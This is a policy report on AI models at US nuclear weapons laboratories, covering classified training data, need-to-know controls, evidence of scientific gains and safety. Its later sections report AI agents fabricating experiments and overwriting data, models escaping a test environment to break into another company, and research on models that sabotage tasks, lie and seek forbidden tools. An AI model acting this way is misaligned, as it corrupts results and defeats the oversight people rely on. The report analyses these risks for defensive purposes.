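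The Pentagon is considering a similar step with military secrets. In March 2026 The Decoder, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reported that models on the Pentagon's classified systems had been allowed to read classified data but not to learn from it. Under the plan, companies would train separate military versions of their models, beginning with unclassified data. The plan would cover surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. It does not determine what DOE will allow for nuclear weapons data.

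### What a trained model remembers

A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text. If a passage appears there often enough, the model can assign each token such a high probability that it reproduces the passage exactly. If the passage is 50 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 99 percent, it will produce all of it about 61 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 90 percent per token, it will do so about 0.5 percent of the time. Even at that rate, someone who could try 1,000 times would almost certainly get the passage at least once, though they would have to recognise it.

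*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) found that larger models memorise more, and that a passage is easier to extract if it appears many times in the training data or if the model is given a longer piece of it to continue. A weapons archive is likely to be repetitive, because it contains drafts, copies and reports that quote one another. Removing duplicates before training reduces memorisation but does not rule it out. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper et al., 2025) found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, one of the models the laboratories used for Chandler, had memorised some famous books almost entirely, although it had not memorised most books.

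These studies look for long, exact copies, but a weapons secret may be a single thickness or pressure. A model could state the number in new wording, and no test for copying would detect it. It could also invent a believable number, and a thief without access to the original documents would have trouble telling it from the real one.

Removing knowledge from a model after training is unreliable. "Unlearning" methods adjust the model's weights until it stops giving the unwanted answers, but much of the knowledge can remain. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested what happened when the weights were then rounded, a routine step to save storage space. For one group of methods, the models showed 21 percent of the supposedly forgotten material before rounding and 83 percent afterwards.

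The dependable way to remove a document from a model is to retrain the model without it. This can be practical, if inconvenient, for a fine-tuned model. Carlson's team trained the 70-billion-weight Llama on all the public papers in 38 hours with 64 processors. Repeating the original training of a frontier model would take far more computing. In either case, the laboratory would also have to find and destroy every copy of the old weights. Federated training makes withdrawal harder, because after the first round of averaging, each laboratory's data has influenced the weights that the others build on.

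After showing that the training worked, Sandia's researchers proposed further research on how to keep Chandler from memorising or replicating the laboratories' data.

### Whether the weights are Restricted Data

The law on nuclear secrets distinguishes classified information from the matter that holds it. The Code of Federal Regulations defines classified matter as anything, physical or electronic, that "contains or reveals" classified information. A file of model weights can plainly qualify. If a user can get a fine-tuned model to state a secret warhead dimension, the file reveals Restricted Data and needs the same protection as a secret report. The criminal provisions in the U.S. Code are also broad, covering documents, notes, instruments and even a "model" that involves or incorporates Restricted Data, though Congress presumably meant a physical model in 1954.

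It is harder to decide how to classify a model that trained on secrets but has never repeated one. I expect the laboratories to give its weights the same classification as the most sensitive data in its training set. The best argument for leaving it unclassified is that a model is not the same thing as its training data. A weapons designer who has read thousands of secret reports can still write an unclassified physics textbook, because reviewers judge only what is in the book. But reviewers can read the whole textbook, and nobody can read 70 billion weights that way. Even if testers fail to extract a secret, a more skilled person might succeed.

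DOE has not published a ruling on this question. Inside a laboratory, a derivative classifier, an employee trained to apply DOE's classification guides, would make the first decision. The regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires a derivative classifier to review anything that may contain Restricted Data, even if it will stay inside the government. DOE's Director of Classification or an official with delegated authority must review anything meant for the public.

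Recent rules on AI mostly concern what people may type into it. In March 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026), which oversees government secrecy, barred agency staff from entering classified information into AI systems not approved for it. The notice applies to information classified under the executive order and does not discuss the classification status of model weights. The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does cover training. It requires staff to follow the markings on any data they use to train a model, and to treat classified information that appears unexpectedly in an answer as a spill. But the policy exempts research and AI that is part of a national security system, so it probably excludes much of the weapons laboratories' classified work.

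Chandler's method has a limit if weights can reveal Restricted Data. The laboratories signed a memorandum of understanding that lets them exchange weights while keeping their documents on site. If a model is trained on classified data, sending its weights might disclose some of the secrets. That could be lawful, since all three laboratories have cleared staff, but need-to-know restrictions would still apply.

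### Need-to-know when one model has read everything

With retrieval, software can check a user's access before passing a document to the model. Terrier links each document to a need-to-know group when the document enters the system. If a user is not in that group, the document should never reach the model, so the model cannot repeat it.

The weak point is document labelling. Lee's *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data* describes a 2026 panel for computing staff at DOE's laboratories, where speakers proposed keeping the original data in a vault that AI never accesses. A separate layer would check each request and pass on only what the user may see. The audience kept asking how to build this from archives whose labels are inconsistent or missing. Classification guidance also differs between laboratories. Lee works for a contractor and may have a commercial interest in large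 data projects, but the problem is real. If only 1 percent of Terrier's two million documents were in the wrong group, 20,000 documents would be open to people who shouldn't see them or hidden from people who should.

Once a model has been fine-tuned on classified reports, software can no longer check whether a user may see each one. The weights do not store the reports separately, so an administrator cannot block one user's access to information about one warhead programme. A laboratory could instruct the model to refuse certain questions, but users regularly find ways around such instructions.

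A laboratory could restrict a model to people who may see everything in its training set, but a model trained on the whole archive would then have very few users. It could instead train a separate model for each combination of permissions. With *k* need-to-know groups there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations, so ten groups could require 1,023 models. Or it could train a small add-on file of weights for each group and load only the ones a user is entitled to. Ten groups would then need ten files, although add-ons trained separately do not always work well together.

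Retrieval therefore looks better for most questions about the archive. It keeps the access check, gives the user a source to read and makes a mistake easier to undo. Fine-tuning makes more sense for skills that many people need, such as writing input files for a weapons code, if the laboratory can teach the model those skills with a narrow set of examples.

Agents complicate even retrieval. An agent might search on behalf of a designer, then pass its results to a second agent working for someone else. Grisham lists the difference between human and agent access among the problems Genesis still has to solve, along with the danger that individually harmless data could reveal a secret when combined. A cautious rule would give an agent no more access than the person who started it and attach the same limits to everything it writes.

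### What the company may take back

OpenAI could not simply copy a version of o3 fine-tuned on Restricted Data to its own servers, whatever its unpublished agreement with the laboratories allows. It also could not use the laboratories' classified questions to improve ChatGPT, because the public model might repeat them.

Lee's panel asked who owns a model that several laboratories have fine-tuned on their classified data, when one party supplied the data, another ran the computers and the government paid. With a commercial model, the developer would have a claim as well. Starting from downloadable models, as the Chandler team did, avoids some of these ownership disputes, because the laboratories can keep the fine-tuned model without sending anything back to Meta.

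The Pentagon's plan offers one possible pattern. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need clearances to see it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* also describes the models as separate versions for military use. A company could still learn something commercially valuable from the work, such as which training method succeeded, if a reviewer agreed that the lesson contained no secrets.

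### Company employees with clearances

An AI researcher can apply for a Q clearance only if DOE, a laboratory or a company with classified work sponsors the application for a particular job. The applicant, who generally has to be a US citizen, fills in a long questionnaire about foreign contacts, finances, drug use and past conduct. If a company wants to hold classified material at its offices, the government must also approve the site and examine whether foreign owners could influence the business. The company can avoid some of this review if its employees read the material only at the laboratory.

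The citizenship rule excludes many AI researchers, so the person who knows most about a particular fault in a model may be unable to see it happen.

In January 2025, OpenAI promised to review nuclear security uses selectively and to have researchers with clearances advise on AI safety. The wording does not make it quite clear whether those researchers carry out the review or only give the advice. OpenAI did not explain what counts as a use case, who can reject one, or what happens if the laboratory disagrees.

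Reviewing every question would be impractical, so OpenAI more likely reviews categories, such as "help with simulation code" or "analysis of plutonium ageing". That might catch a project the company would object to from the start, but not a gradual change in what people ask. OpenAI could learn about such a change only from records that the laboratory controls.

A cleared reviewer who objected to a use could tell OpenAI's management that it was unacceptable, but perhaps not why, because the reason might be Restricted Data. Management would have to trust the reviewer's judgement or rely on a description that the laboratory had approved. The review is still useful, because a cleared employee can ask questions that laboratory staff have not considered. But without published rules or results, outsiders have no good reason to treat it as a firm limit on how the laboratories use o3.

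### How a bug report leaves a classified network

To illustrate the rules, suppose a designer at Livermore gives the model on Venado a long table of pressures inside a weapon and asks for a program to plot them. Some rows are in kilobars and others in gigapascals. One gigapascal is ten kilobars, but partway through the table the model starts treating the two as equal, so the graph shows a pressure of 500 kilobars as 500 gigapascals instead of 50. The designer notices the jump and reports it to the staff who run the model.

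The staff cannot forward the conversation to OpenAI, because the pressures are secret. Deleting the name of the weapon would not be enough, since the numbers might identify it. They first reproduce the fault on the classified network and find that it appears only in tables of more than about 200 rows. Then they write a new example on an unclassified computer, with made-up pressures for water. This is safer than editing the secret file, because the edited copy might still contain traces of the original.

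A derivative classifier checks the new example, considering the range of the numbers as well as each value, because an unusual range of pressures could hint at what the designer was studying. If the classifier is unsure, the laboratory's classification office can help. Sandia National Laboratories' *Getting Started With Classified* describes this role, which someone at Livermore would also need to fill. The approved report might read: "In tables of more than 200 rows with mixed units, the model stops converting kilobars correctly."

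That report is useful, but OpenAI's engineers may fail to reproduce the fault. They might be testing a newer model, or the problem might depend on an abbreviation in the original table that is missing from the water example. They ask for the exact prompt, and the laboratory has to refuse. Each further question and answer may need another review, so it might take weeks to explain a fault that an ordinary customer could explain in an afternoon.

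A cleared OpenAI engineer at Livermore could, with the laboratory's permission, see a classified table and realise that the model is confusing a unit with the abbreviation for a weapon part. The engineer may not tell uncleared colleagues about the part, even after leaving the company. Even advice to "test this abbreviation" could reveal classified information. The engineer can ask a classification reviewer to approve a broader suggestion, such as testing tables that use the same letters for units and labels. NNSA similarly wrote a list of nuclear risk indicators that it could share with Anthropic.

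Some failures may be impossible to report usefully. If the model worked out a secret fact about warheads from public sources, the laboratory could not confirm to uncleared staff that the answer was right. The laboratory might ask OpenAI to make the model refuse a broad group of questions, without explaining which one mattered. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to make its public model less helpful because of a request it could not check.

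Sending information into the laboratory is easier than getting it out. OpenAI can send a warning, a set of tests or a new model without seeing anything secret, although the laboratory still has to inspect the files before loading them. The laboratory may not wait for OpenAI to address the unit error. Its staff can add an instruction for the model to convert every pressure to gigapascals first, and have a short conventional program check the result.

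## What is known about the scientific gains

Frontier models save laboratory scientists time on some tasks, especially where a scientist can check the answer quickly. It is not known whether the laboratories produce more science as a result, because there appears to be no public comparison between research groups that had the models and similar groups that did not.

### From forecasts to controlled comparisons

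The boldest claims are forecasts. At the AI Jam in February 2025, OpenAI president Greg Brockman hoped that AI would make scientists "10 times or 100 times more effective", according to OpenAI. Anthropic wrote of compressing decades of scientific progress into a few years. Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, told Congress that AI was already 100 to 10,000 times faster than traditional systems, and that an adversary who adopted it first would be "1,000x better", Zhang reported. Gil's claim about speed is believable for some calculations, such as the simulations that surrogate models replace. It does not follow that an adversary would be 1,000 times better, because calculation is only one part of research. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell AI models, and Gil had a budget to defend.

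User numbers are more reliable, but they only show that people find a tool worth using. Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote in 2025 that the laboratories regularly used OpenAI's models for "hundreds of applications", but it did not say how well any of them worked.

Testimonials at least describe an effect. Nancy Washton, a chemist who helps teach colleagues about AI at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), said in the lab's article *Researchers Put Frontier AI Models Through Paces to See What Sticks* (2025), "As a scientist, I can do five times as much working with AI." A successful demonstration, such as the Aires Tide test vehicle, is better evidence because it produces something tangible, though its makers usually choose the task.

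Benchmarks are sets of tasks with known answers. Researchers can use them to measure a model's error rate, and other people can repeat the test, but the tasks may not resemble research. Only a comparison with a control group shows what would have happened without the model.

Most of the evidence from the laboratories consists of people's estimates of their own speed, which can be far off. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks and were allowed to use AI on about half of them, chosen at random. They took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown probably no longer holds, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust such estimates.

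### What laboratory scientists found

Los Alamos began testing o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, the day after its release in September 2024. Pruet, Duraisamy and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security*, describe how almost twenty researchers each chose a substantial technical problem and had a few days to solve it with the model. They then rated the results on five-point scales. These are some of the 16 projects:

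| Project | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Algebra for a quantum algorithm | Took about an hour instead of a day, including checking |
| Geometry of colour perception | Took two days instead of an estimated two weeks, with a lot of human correction |
| Translating old code for graphics processors | Took 2–3 minutes; in a simple case the new program ran 240 times faster |
| Combustion theory | Little gain, because incomplete or overly broad answers often slowed the work |
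| Controlling an unstable system | Failed; the model kept insisting on wrong solutions |
| Designing a fusion capsule | Reached about 10¹⁶ simulated neutrons in around ten attempts; the researcher's earlier work with a standard search method had passed 10¹⁸ |

The algebra result is the most persuasive, because it includes the time spent checking. The factor of 240 measures how fast a program ran on a different kind of chip, so it is weak evidence of how much faster the researcher worked. The two weeks given for the colour project is an estimated time for work that nobody did.

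Participants rated the solution acceptable or better in 80 percent of the projects. The other 20 percent is the study's nearest equivalent to an error rate. Most participants compared the model to a master's or PhD student, and they generally found its ideas only modestly novel.

The fusion project shows why errors are hard to count. The model recommended a material partly because its higher X-ray emission would reduce early heating of the fuel, but higher emission would increase that heating. The researcher, who knew the field but was not an expert, warned that such mistakes sound right to someone reading quickly. A participant who missed one would have rated the solution too highly.

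Pruet and colleagues state that the study was not meant to be rigorous or statistically defensible. Participants chose their own problems, and nobody solved the same problems without the model.

Argonne ran a larger exercise with the same model on 1 November 2024, when its researchers held 180 conversations about problems from their own work. Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues (2025), in *EAIRA*, report the survey that followed:

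- 82 percent considered such models very important or critical to their team's success.
- 59 percent thought they noticeably or significantly improved productivity.
- 50 percent rated the solutions as strong or exceptional.
- 21 percent found the solutions notably novel or groundbreaking.

Most of the researchers wanted the model even though few thought it had produced a notably new idea. That makes sense if the model is mainly useful for routine work.

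The Argonne team looked for o1-preview's weaknesses by having another language model, Llama 3.3, grade it on 29 scientific skills in 125 of the conversations. Llama rated o1-preview well on knowledge and clear explanation, and less well on designing experiments, reasoning about causes and judging evidence. Cappello and colleagues call this grading a proof of concept and say people still need to check it, since language models tend to grade more generously than human reviewers.

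In a more in-depth test, two researchers asked several models how to save the state of an AI model during training without slowing it down. A team had published a prizewinning solution that year. GPT-4o needed five prompts to reach the key insight, and o1-preview, with added instructions suited to science, needed one. Perplexity Pro, which can search the web, got the top grade at several steps, partly because it found the published paper. Finding papers is useful in an assistant, but it is little evidence of how the tool would do on an unsolved problem. Comparing models on one task took the two researchers five to six hours, so this kind of test is hard to do at scale.

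GPT-4 showed a different weakness on a chemistry benchmark in the same paper. Its predictions of a molecule's properties generally got worse when the team wrote the molecule in another standard notation, a change that would not hinder a chemist who understood the molecule.

These studies tested models from 2023 and 2024, so newer models may not make the same errors. Later work at the weapons laboratories is more ambitious, but nobody timed a human expert on the simulation campaigns that Livermore's design assistant ran. Los Alamos's research agent was tested against a standard search method, though its background knowledge gave it an initial advantage.

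### The AI Jam's missing report

The 1,000 Scientist AI Jam should have produced much better evidence. OpenAI counted about 1,500 scientists, more than 4,000 research questions and over 20,000 prompts. PNNL promised a follow-up report on the findings, as did OpenAI's *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session*. Twenty-one months later, no such report appears to be public. The public evidence is mostly testimony, such as a participant's comment, quoted in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models*, about having "a much better grasp of the abilities and limitations" of the models.

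According to Argonne National Laboratory's *1000-Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025), the laboratories and the AI companies both had to review publications based on the collected conversations, for a period still to be decided. Each company could also flag material for removal if it came from sessions that used its models. No outside publication could link results to a particular model unless every participating company agreed. Laboratories have good reasons to remove sensitive data, but these rules also gave the companies a say in what the public learned about their products.

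The rules also let the companies train their models on the conversations. This may have made the models better at science, but it made the questions unreliable for testing later models, which may do well only because they were trained on those conversations.

With these studies included, the best public evidence of scientific gains in each case is as follows:

| Case | Best public evidence | Type |
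|---|---|---|
| ASCI | A 2003 outside review that called its tools essential but incomplete | Expert review |
| Anthropic and NNSA | None, since the work was about safety | None |
| Commercial chatbots | The Los Alamos and Argonne exercises with o1-preview | Testimonials, collected by survey |
| o3 on Venado | A Los Alamos manager's account of overwhelming demand | Testimonial |
| Genesis Mission | Aires Tide, which probably began before Genesis | Single demonstration |
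| Machine learning in weapons work | Los Alamos's agent against a standard search method | Benchmark |
| Classified weapons data | The number of documents that the Terrier chatbot can search | Size of the system |

An unpublished controlled trial may exist, because the biology test that OpenAI and Los Alamos planned in 2024 would need some comparison with people working without GPT-4o.

### What doubling American science would mean

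The Genesis Mission's official goal is measurable, but its wording varies. In its launch announcement, published by NETL as *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation*, DOE promises to double "the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". DOE's website for the mission replaces "science and engineering" with "research and innovation". Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) applies the goal to US research and development, on which the country spends roughly $1 trillion a year. Companies do most of that spending, and DOE does not direct their research.

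Productivity normally means output divided by input. To double it in ten years, American researchers would have to get about 7.2 percent more from the same money and effort every year. Output is harder to define. Papers and patents are easy to count, but a language model can help people write more of them without discovering more. Citations take years to build up, and they also rise when everyone publishes more. The word "impact" makes the goal ambiguous. DOE presumably does not mean that total value should quadruple, but its wording allows that reading, because each dollar could produce twice as many results and the average result could be twice as valuable.

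The goal also needs a baseline, because scientists would be using AI in 2035 even without Genesis. Suppose their productivity doubles, but would have risen by 60 percent without the program. Genesis would then have raised it by 25 percent (2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25), although DOE could truthfully announce that it had met its goal.

The Department of Energy (DOE) does not appear to have published a metric or a baseline. Its main page on the programme, *The Genesis Mission* (2025), has neither. Zhang reported that when Congress asked about success in December 2025, Gil listed computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, the models' problem-solving ability, and whether scientists adopt them. These are reasonable measures for managing a computing programme, but all four could double without any change in the amount of science produced.

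In February 2026 Gil told FedScoop that Genesis would show "quite a lot of results this year". By November Genesis had a working platform and hundreds of funded projects, and Gil told Wilkinson that its consortium had grown to around 70 organisations. These are mostly means of doing science rather than results, though projects that are only months old can't reasonably be expected to have produced major discoveries.

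The president's order does not mention doubling. It requires an annual report that, according to the White House, must cover the state of the platform and "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies," but DOE does not have to publish the report.

*Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, a paper from the Washington think tank IFP, argues that DOE should choose fewer challenges and define outcomes that Congress can check. A few of the original 26 challenges already have numerical targets. DOE wants to build nuclear power plants at least twice as fast and halve their operating costs, and to improve the cost and reliability of electricity by at least 10 percent. IFP's approach is more promising than trying to measure all of American science at once, because it is hard to use a count of users to hide a delayed reactor or an expensive electricity bill. DOE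 would still need to separate the effect of AI from that of other changes, such as faster licensing.

### Why more activity may not mean more results

In research on software development described by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. People still had to decide what to build, review the code and make the parts work together.

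A simple formula from computing explains much of this. If a fraction *f* of a project's time becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. One Los Alamos researcher reported drafting a paper about 30 times faster with o1-preview. If drafting takes 10 percent of a project's time, that makes the project only about 11 percent faster. If half the time goes to building equipment and waiting for experiments, even instant answers to every question could at most double the pace. At Washton's fivefold speed, AI would have to help with 62.5 percent of the work to double the project's overall speed.

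The formula assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, but that work can grow. If a model proposes ten alloys in the time a scientist used to need for one, there are ten alloys to test. Pruet and colleagues noticed that the gains depended heavily on how quickly a researcher could check the model's output.

There is a serious argument that this caution is already out of date. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis after more than 160 years of attempts. The same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that settles how fast computers can multiply very large matrices, as Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Both are results rather than activity, and they are clearly new even without a control group. The laboratories saw an early sign of this in 2024, when o1-preview solved at its first attempt a calculation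 that a researcher at Los Alamos needed for a proof. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed to complete it even with hints.

The formula also assumes that research methods stay the same, but scientists with a good enough model might find a theoretical answer that makes an experiment unnecessary, or run one decisive experiment instead of twenty.

This argument is convincing for mathematics and for much of the theory and programming at the laboratories, where checking is fast and sometimes automatic. It is weaker for research on ageing plutonium or new reactor materials. Drug development is a useful comparison. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave a drug found with AI to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. AI can find a candidate drug sooner, but researchers still have to wait to see how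 patients respond. The gains at the laboratories are therefore likely to be very uneven, and an average for "American science" would hide most of what a research manager needs to know.

### A study that could settle it

DOE could measure the scientific gains from AI by giving research groups access in stages. Almost every scientist can now use some chatbot, so the study would have to test something scarcer, such as a large budget for AI agents or early use of the newest models. Companies have promised Genesis a limited supply of both. DOE would use a lottery to assign groups to receive them immediately or six, twelve or eighteen months later. Every group would eventually get access, which should make the delay easier to accept.

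At any given time, researchers could compare groups that have access with groups still waiting for it. A simple before-and-after comparison would mix up the effect of access with the effects of changes in models, budgets and staff during the study.

The study would not need to be enormous. Suppose output typically varies between similar groups by a factor of about 1.65, which is a standard deviation of 0.5 on a natural-log scale. In a simple comparison of two equal sets of groups, with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 percent threshold, each set needs about 15.7 × 0.5² ÷ (ln *r*)² groups, where *r* is the factor by which output improves. Detecting a doubling would take about 9 groups in each set, and detecting a 25 percent gain would take about 80. Staggered access would change the exact numbers, but DOE had 297 Genesis projects by October 2026, so it could plausibly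 detect an effect of either size.

Before the lottery, each group would write down the results it hopes to achieve, and outside experts would rate how difficult they are. The study would then count:

- results that reviewers confirm, without knowing which groups had access
- the time from an approved research question to a confirmed result
- the share of AI-suggested designs that work in a real experiment
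- serious errors found in a random audit of finished work
- software that other people are still using a year later
- the full cost, including staff time spent checking and the normal price of any free credits

Papers would be worth recording but should not be the deciding measure. Records of prompts, lines of code and hours of use would help explain the results and show whether the waiting groups were buying similar tools themselves.

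The study should run for at least three years, since a shorter one would favour fields such as mathematics, where results come quickly. No single model would stay current for that long, so the study would measure the value of having the best available model. Weapons groups could take part if reviewers with clearances judged their work and DOE published only the totals. DOE should commit in advance to publishing the results with the models named, and let the companies remove only genuine trade secrets.

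## Safety of AI models inside weapons laboratories

Herbert Lin described to Scientific American a range of AI uses that runs from grammar checking to decisions to launch nuclear weapons. None of the agreements between AI companies and the laboratories covers launch decisions. The laboratories use AI in the middle of that range, to write code, search archives and run simulations. A model could still do harm in this work, most obviously by making mistakes.

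### Plausible errors in work few people can check

Mistakes are harder to catch in weapons research than in most science because only a few people have the clearance and need-to-know for a given problem, and outsiders cannot try to repeat the result. Language models make this harder because their mistakes often look like competent work. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes programs that were valid and suited to the context but calculated the wrong thing. In one test, researchers asked an agent to read measurements off a graph. It invented some of them without expressing any doubt, and the researchers had to do the job by hand.

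DOE wants software to do something similar with its archive of nuclear test records. If a model invented a pressure reading from a 1960s test, scientists might adjust a correct code to match it. That error would be worse than one in a single calculation, because later checks would rely on the false record.

*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) argues that scientists can tell a sound answer from an invented one only by redoing the work. This is too strong for some tasks. For example, scientists can test a new program by running it on a problem with a known answer, which takes much less time than writing the program. The claim is closer to the truth for a summary of 300 classified reports.

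A second AI agent can do some of the checking. Language models judge their own reasoning poorly, so *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) recommends using a separate agent that cannot see the first agent's reasoning and preferably runs on a different language model. It also recommends tracing every reported number to code that actually ran.

Using a different model for the second review matters because it may miss different errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 results contain a serious error and each reviewer alone would catch 80 percent of those errors. The first reviewer misses 10. A second reviewer with unrelated weaknesses would reduce that to 2, but one with exactly the same blind spots would miss all 10. A good second reviewer is harder to find on a classified network with only one frontier model, though a laboratory could use a downloadable model.

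Errors are probably the most serious of these risks currently, because they require no unusual ability or bad intent. The AI researcher van der Weij started an online discussion of Keating's Vox article, in which one commenter worried less about losing control of o3 than about its "catastrophic willingness to bluff". A forum comment is weak evidence, but Los Alamos's research agent, running on models from the same period, reported experiments it had never performed.

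### Dependence and the training of junior scientists

Gary Grider's remark about how quickly people at Los Alamos came to depend on o3 can be read as praise, but it also raises the question of what they would do without it. Junior researchers used to learn by doing the routine work that AI can now do. Earl Lawrence, chief scientist of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Vox that "we need to be intentional about how we train the next generation of scientists."

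Setting up a simulation, watching it crash and working out why teaches a junior scientist which results to distrust. If an agent does all this, the scientist gets the result without the experience, and may be the senior reviewer of agents' work 15 years later. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, cites critics who say these systems lack tacit laboratory knowledge. Some staff therefore still need to have that knowledge. The weapons laboratories are especially vulnerable if their staff lack it, because universities cannot teach the classified parts of the job and designers cannot use nuclear tests to check their judgement.

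Los Alamos has replaced skilled work with machines before. In 1943 the physicists Nicholas Metropolis and Richard Feynman had people with desk calculators race IBM punch-card machines. The people kept up for two days before they tired. Weapons physics continued without hand calculation, and Grider hopes that scientists can now stop writing code too.

The comparison with punch-card machines is reassuring about staff losing practice at typing code, but less reassuring about them losing practice at deciding whether to believe a result. A physicist could check a punch-card machine by working through a small case by hand, but checking a language model's choice of approximation takes the kind of judgement that people used to develop through routine work. Laboratories could ask junior staff to solve some problems before they see the model's answer, or give them faulty output and see whether they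 notice. It is not publicly known whether Los Alamos does either, or whether anyone there is measuring changes in skill.

### Agents that act outside their instructions

An AI agent can act on a mistake before anyone notices it, as Los Alamos's research agent did when it overwrote a data file with invented numbers. The agent had a task to finish and permission to change the file, which was enough to cause the error without hostile intent.

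In a more serious case, which became public in the summer of 2026, OpenAI models under test left their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff did not notice the misbehaviour for weeks. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* covered escapes at both companies.

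An AI agent on a weapons laboratory's network could corrupt results, delete data, or carry information from one need-to-know group to another, but it could not set off a warhead. Physical danger becomes more plausible if agents steer experiments or draft safety analyses for hazardous buildings, as DOE plans under Genesis.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that the government should treat a model with access to classified data as a possible insider threat. In experiments, models have sabotaged tasks, lied about their actions and tried to reach tools they were not supposed to use. The paper acknowledges that models may not behave this way outside such tests. Its stronger point is that most government rules on insiders refer to "a person", so programmes that vet and watch employees may not cover a model with similar access.

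Van der Weij thinks o3 itself is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and there are good reasons to agree. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems could not make humanity lose control. They would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. But the safety report came out before the Hugging Face incident became public, and the laboratories will want newer models than o3.

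Ordinary limits on access would prevent much of the nearer-term harm. For example, read-only access to original test data would prevent an agent from overwriting it, whatever its reasons. Someone also has to be responsible for setting those limits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents", for the Hugging Face break-in (Yildirim, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*). Responsibility would be harder to assign at Los Alamos, where OpenAI trained the model, a contractor runs it and NNSA oversees the contractor.

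### Safeguards relaxed for weapons work

Companies train public chatbots to refuse some questions about nuclear weapons, and these refusals would make the chatbots nearly useless to a weapons designer. NNSA's administrator has said only that the commercial model used for Aires Tide has safeguards configured for national security work. Companies already make versions with modified safeguards for other customers. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* describes Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5 with safeguards removed in some areas.

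The case for relaxing a model's refusals is strong when all its users have clearances. Refusing to discuss plutonium pits with someone whose job is to design them protects nobody, and it could push that person towards a worse tool. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) makes a similar case for cybersecurity. When Hugging Face's security team investigated a break-in, it ran into safety controls on commercial AI services.

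Removing more of a model's safeguards than the work requires is dangerous. Schneier (2026) points out in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that OpenAI was testing its models without the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. Leaving the filters out made sense for a test of hacking ability, but it also meant that they could not protect a real company.

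A weapons laboratory can set separate rules for what a model may discuss and what it may do. Designers may need frank answers about high explosives, but that does not justify letting the model open restricted files or submit jobs without approval. Software outside the model can enforce those limits even if the model no longer refuses any request. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it changed any safeguards in the copy of o3 at Los Alamos, or which ones.

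### Help for an insider who means harm

An employee who wants to steal secrets or sabotage a project already has some access. A model could help them find the important documents in a large collection and understand a specialty they never studied. No one is publicly known to have used a laboratory's AI this way. Insiders can also do enormous damage without AI, as the FBI official Robert Hanssen, one of the insiders Pistillo and colleagues list, did when he spied for Moscow.

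Asking a model also leaves a record. The government already requires monitoring of users' activity on classified networks, and a string of questions unrelated to someone's job may be easier to spot than unusual reading in a paper archive. The records help only if someone examines them and the search software enforces need-to-know.

Sabotage may be harder to detect than theft. An insider could place a misleading document where the model will retrieve it, and experiments at Sandia have shown that such documents can corrupt a chatbot's answers. If the model already makes occasional mistakes, colleagues might assume the bad answer is another one and not suspect sabotage.

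### What a closed network changes

Venado has no internet connection, which makes outside attacks on o3 harder and means that a misbehaving agent could not simply break into another company, as OpenAI's agent did. This protection is incomplete, however. The Associated Press article *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* reports that the model found the vulnerabilities during tests with US intelligence agencies. An agent that the laboratory has installed on a classified network is already past the outer defences, so the barriers between users, projects and files inside the network matter more.

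A laboratory that runs a model in-house loses most of the developer's help in finding and fixing faults. OpenAI took weeks to notice misbehaviour on its own computers, where it could examine anything. On the Venado supercomputer, laboratory staff do the monitoring. They see only their own users, so they may miss a rare fault that a company would find among millions of conversations. Even when OpenAI finds a fault, its correction may reach Venado late or not at all.

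Federal policy now favours this independence from the developer. The White House memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, calls for contracts or other measures to prevent companies from disabling an AI system that national security staff depend on, or materially changing it without the government's knowledge and approval. That would protect a laboratory from a sudden withdrawal like Anthropic's that same month. It would also prevent a company from switching off a model it had just found to be dangerous, so the laboratory needs its own people who can recognise the danger and shut the model down.

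### Why laboratory staff and AI researchers see the risk differently

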